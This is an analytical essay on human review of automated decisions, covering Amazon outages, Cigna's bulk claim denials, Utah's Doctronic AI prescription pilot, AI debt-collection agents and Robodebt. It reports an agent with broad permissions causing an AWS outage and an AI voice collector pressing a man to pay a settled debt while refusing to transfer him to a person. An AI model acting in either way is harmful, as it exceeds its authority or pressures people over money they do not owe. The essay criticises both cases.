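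Amazon has published no figures on the effect of mandatory peer review, and a few months without a similar outage would prove little because such outages are rare. The December outage was mild because it affected Cost Explorer, which displays spending and which customers can manage without for half a day. An unsupervised agent with equally broad permissions could do far more damage in a service that stores customers' data or runs their applications, so the mildness of this outage doesn't show that the rule is excessive.

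### The retail outages of March 2026

In March, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping website, a separate business from AWS, in a single week. One of them, on 5 March, locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The newspaper had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the later one did not. CNBC also viewed internal documents and reported the deletion, according to Fortune (2026).

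Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions. Someone at Amazon evidently believed at first that AI-assisted changes were part of a pattern, but the deleted phrase could have been either an embarrassing truth or a drafting error.

In the one incident that Amazon connects to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and attributes the size of the disruption to systems that let a user error spread too far. That explanation is strained, because by Amazon's own account the bad advice came from the tool. The mistake reached the system even though a person had to act on the advice first. It is not public whether the engineer had any way to check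 it.

The reports about new approval rules conflict more directly. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, following the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Without a published copy of the rule, the sign-off requirement remains disputed.

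Better evidence supports a broader tightening of Amazon's controls on changes. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the site's most critical parts, according to CNBC's reporting as relayed by Roytburg. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, also drawing on reports of internal documents, describes a temporary reset covering about 335 systems that handle tasks such as ordering and payments. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the extra steps apply to every change in those systems, including changes made without AI tools.

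Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than the disputed one. Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes works only if engineers declare that they used AI, and it is unclear whether the engineer who took advice from the tool would have counted as making an AI-assisted change. A rule based on the system affected avoids that question, because the deployment software can identify the system regardless of where the idea for the change came from.

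## Doctors as reviewers: Cigna's claim denials and Utah's prescription renewals

Amazon could choose whether to require a second engineer, but human review is often mandatory in American health care. In many states an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it for medical reasons, and normally only a licensed clinician can authorise a prescription. The insurer Cigna still used doctors but had them sign denials in bulk. Utah is letting a company's AI renew prescriptions while doctors check each one, and plans to drop that check if a trial goes well.

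### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is matching software, not an AI agent. Each claim has one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's condition, and the software checks the pair against a list of what Cigna accepts for that condition. If the codes don't match, it flags the claim. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches, according to former employees quoted in an extract published by Consumer Action (2023), a consumer group.

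The extract comes from an investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas checking every claim for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours. The doctors did not have to open the patient's file. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor who said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds: "We literally click and submit."

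These figures measure speed, not accuracy, and many of the denials may have been correct. But a doctor who sees only the data the software used can do little more than repeat its result. Suppose a patient's notes explain why she needed a test that is unusual for her diagnosis. Software that compares codes cannot use the explanation, and a doctor will find it only by opening the file.

Cigna also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Former employees said the listed tests and treatments typically cost a few hundred dollars each, and that the company knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. Cigna saved money whenever a wrong denial went unchallenged, while the patient got a bill that could become a debt.

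Cigna rejected the criticism. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that used no AI and had matched codes for more than a decade. The company said the review took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. It also said that most claims handled by PxDx were paid automatically, and that the tool sped up payments to doctors for common, inexpensive services.

Cigna is right that PxDx is not AI, but the complaint was about the doctors' review, which would have been no better if a language model had flagged the claims. The harm is limited because the denials came after treatment. A patient who has already had an ultrasound only loses money, though she may hesitate before having another. Faster payment is a benefit when the codes match, but it doesn't help with the claims that a doctor had to decide. Cigna could have defended those denials as the mechanical application of a coverage list,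 but ProPublica reported that it labelled the services "not medically necessary", which is a medical judgement.

### What the courts and states have required

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Crooks and Liars (2023), a political blog quoting a news report, names two of them. Suzanne Kisting-Leung's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and Ayesha Smiley's doctor had ordered a vitamin D deficiency test. Their complaint alleges that signing denials without opening medical records violated the state's unfair competition law. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* and let others go ahead. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

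California has since prohibited insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a licensed doctor or another competent health professional must make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, and it applies to reviews after treatment, so neither of those defences would exempt a tool like PxDx.

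Texas and Arizona passed their own laws in 2025. Texas's SB 815 forbids using an automated system to make all or part of a decision against the patient. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

Clicking through 50 unopened files would thus not meet the standard of review that California and Arizona set. But none of the three laws sets a minimum review time, caps a doctor's caseload or requires insurers to measure how many errors their reviewers miss. SB 1120 requires periodic performance checks, but only of the software. Enforcement therefore depends on records of what reviewers did, such as the internal spreadsheets behind ProPublica's figures, and outsiders seldom see such records. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers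 fund themselves.

### How Utah's pilot works

In January 2026 Utah announced that AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State and federal laws don't allow this. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

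The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs.
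3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health.
4. It approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.
5. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances and injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the list includes metformin and statins, for which the memorandum names laboratory values that matter, and chlorthalidone, for which it proposes a blood test.

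News coverage overstated how many cases doctors would check before the AI could act alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, following Politico, reported 250 prescriptions per class of medication, which would have meant 2,250 across the nine classes listed. Under the signed agreement, doctors check renewals in advance for only the first 250 patients in total. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the AI has made it. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

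The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no score it must reach to move to the next. State officials can insist on better results because they can cancel the pilot at any time, but neither patients nor the company can know in advance what score would be enough.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live, called in April for its immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every refill (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good defence of the first phase, but it cannot justify the third, in which most renewals would have no doctor's review.

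### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results Utah published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

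Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a more favourable figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that either the first doctor or a second one considered appropriate. The second doctor looked at cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also rechecked the cases that the first approved, they might have disagreed with some of them.

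Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent kidney diagnosis, the reviewer might have had no sign that anything was missing. Surescripts would not necessarily help, because a record of dispensed drugs doesn't reliably show laboratory results, a new pregnancy or an allergic reaction to a single dose.

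The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for ordinary cases, but if doctors often disagree among themselves, an agreement rate is too coarse to detect a dangerous mistake in one case in a thousand. The American College of Physicians (2026) also argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and warned that automation bias could affect the reviewers.

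The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at most. It also says the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In August the pilot was still in its first phase.

### What a clean run of 250 would show

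Suppose doctors had found no errors in the first 250 cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^250. That chance is 5% when p is about 1.2% and smaller when p is higher, so 1.2% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, gives nearly the same answer.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
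|---|---|---|
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (first and second phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The 1.2% bound is a pessimistic upper limit on the error rate, and the true rate could be far lower. An error rate of 1.2% might be tolerable for an antihistamine or a vitamin, but not if the errors caused serious bleeding. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, a trial of 250 renewals would have a 78% chance of missing the problem.

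Pooling the drugs leaves even more uncertainty about the error rate for any particular kind. Five of the 192 drugs reduce blood clotting. If patients were spread evenly across the list, about seven of the 250 would be taking one of these five. Even if the trial found no errors in those seven cases, the upper bound on the error rate for these drugs would be roughly 35%. Actual demand will differ, but the trial doesn't require a minimum number of cases for any drug.

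The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2.4%. It further assumes that future cases resemble those in the trial. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it overly cautious. That may help patients, but the retuned system would approve cases that the earlier one referred, and the earlier results would provide little evidence of how often those approvals are wrong.

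In the first five months, doctors withheld approval from 9% of the recommended renewals. Not all of these were errors, and somebody has to decide which ones were before the state can calculate an error rate.

Monthly sampling would be slow to find a rare dangerous error, and the patient might have finished the pills before a reviewer saw it. If there were 10,000 renewals a month (an invented figure) and one in every 10,000 contained such an error, a 10% sample would include one about once in ten months, and a 5% sample about once in twenty.

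The pilot's defenders can point out that existing practice is a low standard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that clinics often process renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense emergency refills from their own records. Delays also cause harm, particularly for the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. A fair trial would therefore compare the AI's error rate with that of ordinary renewals, not with zero. But Utah has no measured error rate for ordinary renewals either, and the office acknowledges that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

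The office's proposals suggest a better approach than a single count of patients. In May it recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it wanted screening questions before every refill, and any sign of bleeding would send the case to a doctor. It also wanted a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These checks apply to the patients most likely to suffer serious harm, and they would continue after the trial.

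### Who answers for a wrong decision

Injured patients can still seek any existing legal remedy from Doctronic under the agreement, and the company must also cover claims against the two state agencies involved. The agreement protects clinicians from professional discipline if they were only the named prescriber on an AI renewal. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a clinician who never saw it, much like a denial at Cigna, although Utah has agreed to this arrangement.

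Doctronic reportedly has malpractice insurance for the AI, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The policy office asked Doctronic to remove the disclaimer and exempt renewals from the cap. The state's slides for the licensing board list updated terms among improvements to the pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

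Utah's plan is still more defensible than Cigna's practice. Utah has announced when its doctors will stop checking, so the licensing board could object beforehand. The trial also produces a record of disagreements that others can examine. At Cigna, a doctor's signature on each denial suggested that the doctor had reviewed the claim, while doctors who did not open files could learn little about how often the software was wrong. But a trial justifies withdrawing the reviewer only if it is large enough to detect the harm the reviewer is there to prevent.

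Utah's newer pilots match the amount of review to the risk somewhat better. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments since October 2026, with doctors checking the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, but the app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The licensing board chose the doctor who oversees the reviews. August AI, which will refill prescriptions for long-term conditions as Doctronic does, needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight.

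## Medical debt: wrong balances, AI collectors and the duty to check

When an insurer refuses a claim, the hospital can bill the patient, and an unpaid bill may pass through several companies before it ends in a lawsuit or on a credit report. Software already does much of the routine work, and AI agents have begun to take over some of it, especially phone calls. There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent corrupting medical-debt records on its own, but that is only mildly reassuring. AcademyHealth's *Hospitals and Medical Debt* points out that hospitals don't routinely report how often they use severe collection measures, and that little is known about which billing products they use. The best evidence on unchecked debts comes from older cases involving ordinary software and credit-card debts, in which lawyers signed lawsuits they had barely looked at.

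### From hospital charge to lawsuit

Suppose a non-profit hospital charges a woman $3,000 for a scan. Her insurer refuses to pay, but her income is low enough for free care under the hospital's policy. An AI agent with permission to change records could introduce an error at any step.

| Step | What an agent could get wrong | Who else then relies on the error | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
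| Hospital charge | Enters the wrong code or bills the scan twice | The insurer | The hospital can correct the claim and resubmit it |
| Insurance decision | Records a temporary refusal as final | The hospital's billing office | The patient can appeal, usually within 180 days |
| Financial-assistance screening | Marks her as ineligible for free care | The billing office and its contractors | The hospital can grant the aid later and refund payments |
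| Billing office | Credits her payment to another account, then refers hers to a collector | The collector | The hospital can recall the account, if it still owns the debt |
| Collector or debt buyer | Ignores her dispute or resells a debt she has paid | The next buyer | The owner can close the account, but she may struggle to recover money she has paid |
| Credit report | Reports a wrong amount or date | Lenders and landlords | The credit bureau can delete the entry, but she may already have lost a loan or a flat |
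| Lawsuit | Files a claim for the wrong balance | The court, then her employer or bank | A court can set the judgment aside, if she acts in time |

A hospital can correct most errors in its own database before an account leaves the billing office. After that, every company that receives the account has its own copy, which the hospital cannot roll back. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) dealt with such a case at Citibank, which had given debt buyers an incorrect interest rate. The order covers people who paid buyers that used that rate (CFPB, 2016). These were credit-card debts, and no AI was involved. But an AI agent could cause the same problem with medical bills if it misread a column in a file and treated the original charge as the amount still owed. Every balance in the file would look plausible, and correcting them would mean tracing everyone who had received the file.

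### AI agents on the phone

Cedar, a company that collects patients' bills for hospitals, sells an AI agent called Kora. According to TechTarget's *Cedar deploys agentic AI for patient billing, financial experience*, Kora answers and places calls, explains bills, takes payments, collects missing insurance details and helps patients enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some of these tasks can change a patient's account. Cedar claims that Kora has handled more than 600,000 inbound conversations with a 40% containment rate, which usually means the share of calls completed without a transfer to a person. If the rate applies to all these conversations, Kora completed about 240,000 alone.

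Containment does not measure accuracy, since a call in which a patient pays money she doesn't owe can also end without a transfer. Cedar also reports that 7.4% more patients attempted payment with Kora than with live agents. But *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in China in which AI callers were substantially worse than human callers at getting borrowers to repay late consumer loans. The systems in that experiment are now old, and Cedar sells Kora, so it is unclear how persuasive current agents are. Neither result shows whether the people who paid owed the money. If a balance is wrong, a more persuasive agent does more harm because more people pay it.

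In 2026, Wired reported that an AI voice agent had called a man, identified as Ben, about a debt he had already settled. The agent, Eve, was working for the collection company ProCollect, and the call concerned a $266 dispute with a former landlord, not a medical bill. According to Futurism's summary of the article, Eve asked for payment by card or bank transfer and would not connect Ben to a person. He eventually drew the agent into a role-play about his debt, and after a few minutes the call went to a human, who confirmed that he had settled.

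This is one man's account, but it suggests that ProCollect had the correct information and that the agent either could not see it or did not use it. The agent could have prevented the problem by no longer asking for money and transferring the call as soon as Ben said he had settled, without anyone having to approve the call in advance.

Wired also reports a claim that Altur, a start-up, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents. Altur's profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator describes a service that collects debts for banks and began in Mexico, so the figure is not a count of American medical-debt calls.

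### The checks that US law already requires

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act requires a collector to tell a consumer how much she owes, and to whom, within five days of first contacting her. If she disputes the debt in writing within 30 days, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent her verification. Regulation F, the CFPB's rules under the Act, requires the collector to itemise the balance. It also prohibits the collector from reporting a debt to a credit bureau before trying to reach her about it, and from selling a debt it knows or should know she has paid or settled.

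A written dispute therefore requires a review before collection can continue, but only if the patient notices the error, understands the notice and writes in time. Telling a voice agent that the debt is settled does not trigger the same duty to stop. The verification may also be superficial. Some courts have accepted a collector's confirmation that its figure matches the creditor's, which would not reveal the creditor's own mistakes. The Act also generally does not apply to a hospital that collects its own bills.

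Section 501(r) of the federal tax code separately requires non-profit hospitals to publish a financial-assistance policy and make a reasonable effort to find out whether a patient qualifies before they take "extraordinary collection actions". These include lawsuits, wage garnishment, liens on property, credit reporting, most sales of debt and refusing non-emergency care because of an unpaid bill. The tax regulations generally require the hospital to wait 120 days after the first bill and give 30 days' written notice before taking these actions. The patient can apply for aid until 240 days after that bill. If she qualifies after the hospital has acted, it must refund what she overpaid and take reasonable steps to reverse the action.

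These rules protect many patients, since 59% of hospitals have policies that permit at least one of these measures and only 4% rule them all out, according to AcademyHealth. But the rules don't cover for-profit hospitals, and a non-profit can comply by sending notices and waiting, without anyone looking at the patient's account. An agent could count the 120 days correctly while every notice went to an old address. A stricter District of Columbia law, described in National Law Review's *D.C. Enacts Broad Medical Debt Protections* (2026), now generally bars collection until 180 days after the first bill and requires that patients get at least 90 days' notice.

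The health-privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle electronic health information for them to record and examine activity in the systems that hold it (45 CFR 164.312(b)). These logs can help establish which account an AI agent changed and when. But the rule doesn't require anyone to approve the change or record the evidence behind it. A collector working for the hospital usually has to comply, but a debt buyer collecting for itself generally doesn't, so the record of changes may end when the hospital sells the account.

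Colorado has adopted rules on automated decisions in debt collection. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains that consumers will be able to correct the data behind an adverse decision and request meaningful human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. A company that refuses a review must justify this with specific evidence. The law takes effect in January 2027, though a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement. Like a dispute under federal law, the review happens after the decision and only if the consumer asks for it.

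### Medical debt on credit reports

About 15 million Americans have medical debt on their credit reports, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, in *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports*. In January 2025 the CFPB finalised a rule that would have removed such debt from reports used for lending decisions. A federal court in Texas voided the rule that July.

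The three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, voluntarily leave some medical debts off credit reports. Foster, in *Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep paid medical collections and collections under $500*, lists the exclusions as debts the patient has paid, debts that started below $500 and debts less than a year old. The bureaus could reverse this policy without a change in the law.

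Washington, D.C., and reportedly at least 17 states have banned medical debt from credit reports (National Law Review, *Washington, D.C. Bans Medical Debt from Credit Reports*). The CFPB has since argued in an interpretive rule that federal law overrides such bans. In November 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of a collection trade group's challenge to Colorado's ban (Konieczny, 2026, *Judge Axes Most Of Debt Collector's Colo. Reporting Ban Suit*), but whether federal law overrides these bans remains unsettled elsewhere.

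In a state without a ban, the woman's $3,000 balance could therefore appear on her credit report after a year, which gives the hospital time to find the mistake. But the bureaus depend on the data they receive, so the exclusions may not protect her if an AI agent has recorded a paid bill as unpaid or entered the wrong date.

### Lawyers who signed debt suits in seconds

A lawyer's signature on a lawsuit is supposed to mean that a lawyer has considered the case. In 2014 the CFPB sued the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, alleging that its lawyers signed lawsuits after barely considering them. The firm worked mostly on credit-card debts and used conventional automation, not AI.

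The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates* (2014) alleges that the firm filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia between 2009 and 2013. It had hundreds of support staff but only 8 to 16 lawyers at any time. One lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in two years, or roughly 1,300 a week. Even working on nothing else, he would have had less than two minutes for each suit in a 40-hour week. The firm allegedly expected its lawyers to spend no more than one minute on each. They checked spelling and grammar, while support staff worked out whom to sue and for how much.

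The firm dropped more than 40,000 of these suits, about 11% of the total, after serving them on consumers. The CFPB believed the firm often dropped suits because it could not prove its claims. The 11% figure is not an error rate, because dropping a small case can be cheaper than proving a valid one. But in most of the suits the consumer settled or never appeared, so nobody tested the claim in court. The firm agreed to pay $3.1 million to resolve the CFPB's case, and the allegations were never proven at trial.

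The evidence on Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey firm, is stronger because the facts were almost undisputed. A federal judge, Kevin McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, traced how one credit-card debt became a lawsuit:

1. Midland, a debt buyer, sent the firm Daniel Bock's name, balance and payment dates electronically.
2. Staff checked that the record was complete.
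3. Two computer checks looked for signs that he had died, gone bankrupt or hired a lawyer, among other problems.
4. The firm sent him a letter and waited 35 days.
5. Other staff checked his address and the time limit for suing, then generated a complaint from a standard form.
6. A lawyer, Ralph Gulko, compared the complaint with a summary of the same data on a second screen and typed "GD", for "good".

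Gulko, a lawyer at a debt collection law firm, had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints for debt collection lawsuits that day and approved 663. Judge McNulty did not object to the automation, but he ruled that a four-second scan was not a meaningful review and that the firm had violated the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act.

None of the firm's checks would have exposed a wrong balance from Midland, because nobody looked at Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that transferred his debt. Another reviewer with the same summary would have made little difference. The Cigna doctors' reviews of claims flagged by PxDx had the same weakness.

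Pressler argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that its forms and computers were good enough for them. That defence has some merit, since a computer search is probably better than a lawyer at finding bankruptcies, and Bock did owe money on his card. He settled the $8,021.57 claim for $3,000. McNulty's ruling therefore concerned the missing review rather than whether the debt was wrong. Mondaq reports that the court later held that the lack of a lawyer's meaningful involvement was itself a concrete injury.

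In 2016 the CFPB acted against Pressler after finding that the firm had filed hundreds of thousands of suits in three states between 2009 and 2014. Its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each suit, sometimes under 30 seconds. Only 19 of the firm's more than 300 employees were lawyers, according to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*. The firm won the vast majority of cases by default because the people it sued did not defend themselves. In those cases, the firm's lawyer was probably the last person who might have caught a mistake.

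Pressler and its named partners paid $1 million, and a debt buyer it worked for paid $1.5 million. Commentary on the legal site JD Supra objected that the regulator was intruding on lawyers' professional judgment. That concern is reasonable for rules that dictate how to argue a case, but less convincing when the lawyers have barely exercised any judgment.

Both firms now had to review documents for each debt before suing and record their compliance. At Hanna, the lawyer had to log in to the consumer's account, which created a record, according to the law firm Smith Debnam. The lawyer also had to check the time limit for suing, any bankruptcy, the address and the court. A log-in proves only that somebody opened the account, but such records can expose reviews done in name only. The four-second figure came from Pressler's own computer records.

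### Software that finds patients entitled to free care

Keeping all automation out of medical billing would hurt patients too. Many patients who qualify for free care never apply, because nobody tells them about it or they are too ill to complete a long form. Software can find them without an application. According to the Lown Institute's *Can AI help reduce medical debt?*, Grady Health, a hospital system in Georgia, says in its policy that it assesses every patient's income electronically at registration and applies the matching discount automatically. Levey (2026), in *Medical Debt Is Crushing Hospital Patients in Los Angeles*, reports that Los Angeles County has helped set up a system that will let every hospital there screen patients for aid, to prevent unaffordable bills.

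The same kind of tool can also help a hospital collect more. The Lown Institute describes a hypothetical mother earning $35,000 who would qualify for free care at most non-profit hospitals. A tool designed to find such patients would cancel her bill, while one that predicts payment might mark her as a promising target for collection because of her good credit score. An Indiana health system's policy defines a score for the probability of collecting at least $50 from a patient within 12 months, but the policy does not fully explain how the system uses the score.

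Both tools could be accurate, since a patient may be poor enough for free care and still be likely to pay. Before collection, a reviewer should therefore check whether the patient qualifies for aid under the hospital's policy, not only whether the payment score is accurate.

### Which changes need a person

The case for requiring human review is much stronger before suing a patient than before cancelling a balance. A wrongful lawsuit harms the patient, while a mistaken cancellation costs the hospital, which chose the software and can limit what it may cancel.

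In an invented example, a lawyer who costs $200 an hour spends ten minutes checking each suit, which costs about $33. If a wrongful suit costs the patient $3,000 on average and the lawyer catches 80% of wrongful suits, the check is worthwhile once more than about 1.4% of suits are wrong. This leaves out the cost of blocking valid suits. A four-second review costs only 22 cents, but it is poor value if it catches almost nothing. The lawyer needs the itemised bill, the insurer's decision, the payment history and the result of the aid screening, not just the summary the software used to write the complaint.

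A person should also approve any sale of the debt or report to a credit bureau, because other companies then act on the hospital's figure. A few days' delay matters little after months of notices. It should do lenders little harm too, since studies cited by the National Consumer Law Center find that medical debts do little or nothing to help predict whether someone will repay a loan.

Referring an account to a collector that works for the hospital is easier to reverse. If the contract lets the hospital recall accounts immediately, automatic checks and human review of a sample may be enough, as long as any dispute stops collection until a person has looked at it. Reminder calls need no advance approval, but the AI agent should have to transfer the call to a person when a patient says she has paid, has other insurance or cannot afford the bill.

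Hospitals under financial strain could fairly object to the cost of checking every reminder. The objection is weaker for lawsuits, since a hospital that cannot spare ten minutes to check a claim can choose not to sue. According to AcademyHealth, the limited data available suggest that severe collection measures bring hospitals little benefit, though it also calls for more rigorous research.

Cancelling a balance usually doesn't need human review first. The charity Undue Medical Debt agreed to buy and cancel $30 billion of old medical bills owed by about 20 million people. KFF Health News' *Blockbuster Deal Will Wipe Out $30 Billion in Medical Debt* reports that the charity is paying $36 million for the debts, or $1.80 a person, and plans to spend another $40 million to process them and to find and inform patients. Even a $5 review of each person's case would have added $100 million, more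 than the rest of the project combined, while wrongly including someone would have wasted only a few dollars.

A hospital's recent bills are worth far more than these old debts, so a faulty rule that wrongly cancelled thousands of recent bills could be expensive. A daily cap on the total that software may cancel would limit the loss, and staff could review a sample afterwards. Staff approval may still be warranted before software cancels a large balance or a bill that an insurer might yet pay. The hospital also has to notify every collector that has a record of the debt, or the patient will keep getting calls about a debt that no longer exists.

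Some changes look helpful or neutral but can still harm a patient. Moving a balance from one account to another relieves one person and charges someone else. Denying a patient free care leaves the existing balance unchanged but allows collection to begin. A person should approve both kinds of change. A person should also approve reinstating a cancelled bill, even when the hospital is only correcting its own mistake, because the patient may have spent the money on rent after learning that she owed nothing.

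## Government debts raised by software: Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS

A government agency can often take what it believes it is owed straight from a person's benefits, pay or tax refund, whereas a hospital usually has to win a lawsuit before it can take money from a patient's wages. In the 2010s two governments removed officials' checks from such debts. Australia used Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019, and Michigan used MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Both used rules-based software, which follows fixed instructions written by people, and neither was an AI agent. A public inquiry found that Robodebt's rules had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

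### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt instead started from the total an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. It divided that total equally among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and lawfully claims benefits from January to June. Her employer reports the A$26,000 as income for the full tax year, which has 26 fortnights.

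| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings she declared while on benefits | Not on benefits | A$0, correctly |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$13,000 over 13 fortnights |

If each extra dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents (an invented rate), the software would calculate a debt of A$6,500. A 10% penalty would raise the debt to A$7,150, even though she had declared everything correctly.

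Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay every fortnight. It would also have cleared this woman if her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, but employers did not have to report exact dates. The method is least reliable for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year. An expert who reported to the inquiry adds in Austaxpolicy that students are especially at risk of errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

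### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of what changed from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

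Robodebt targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers would have needed about 43 years to review them at the old pace. After the online system's full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. The Commission points out that officers had probably already found most of the overpaid money by reviewing the largest mismatches, so the scheme applied a weaker check to cases with less to recover.

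Recipients now had to disprove the debt. They received an income figure and a period of employment, and the department could treat both as correct if they did not supply better evidence. Some of the income was about five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

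Many people never responded, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that might be years out of date. Replying could also backfire, because people who confirmed their annual income were not warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

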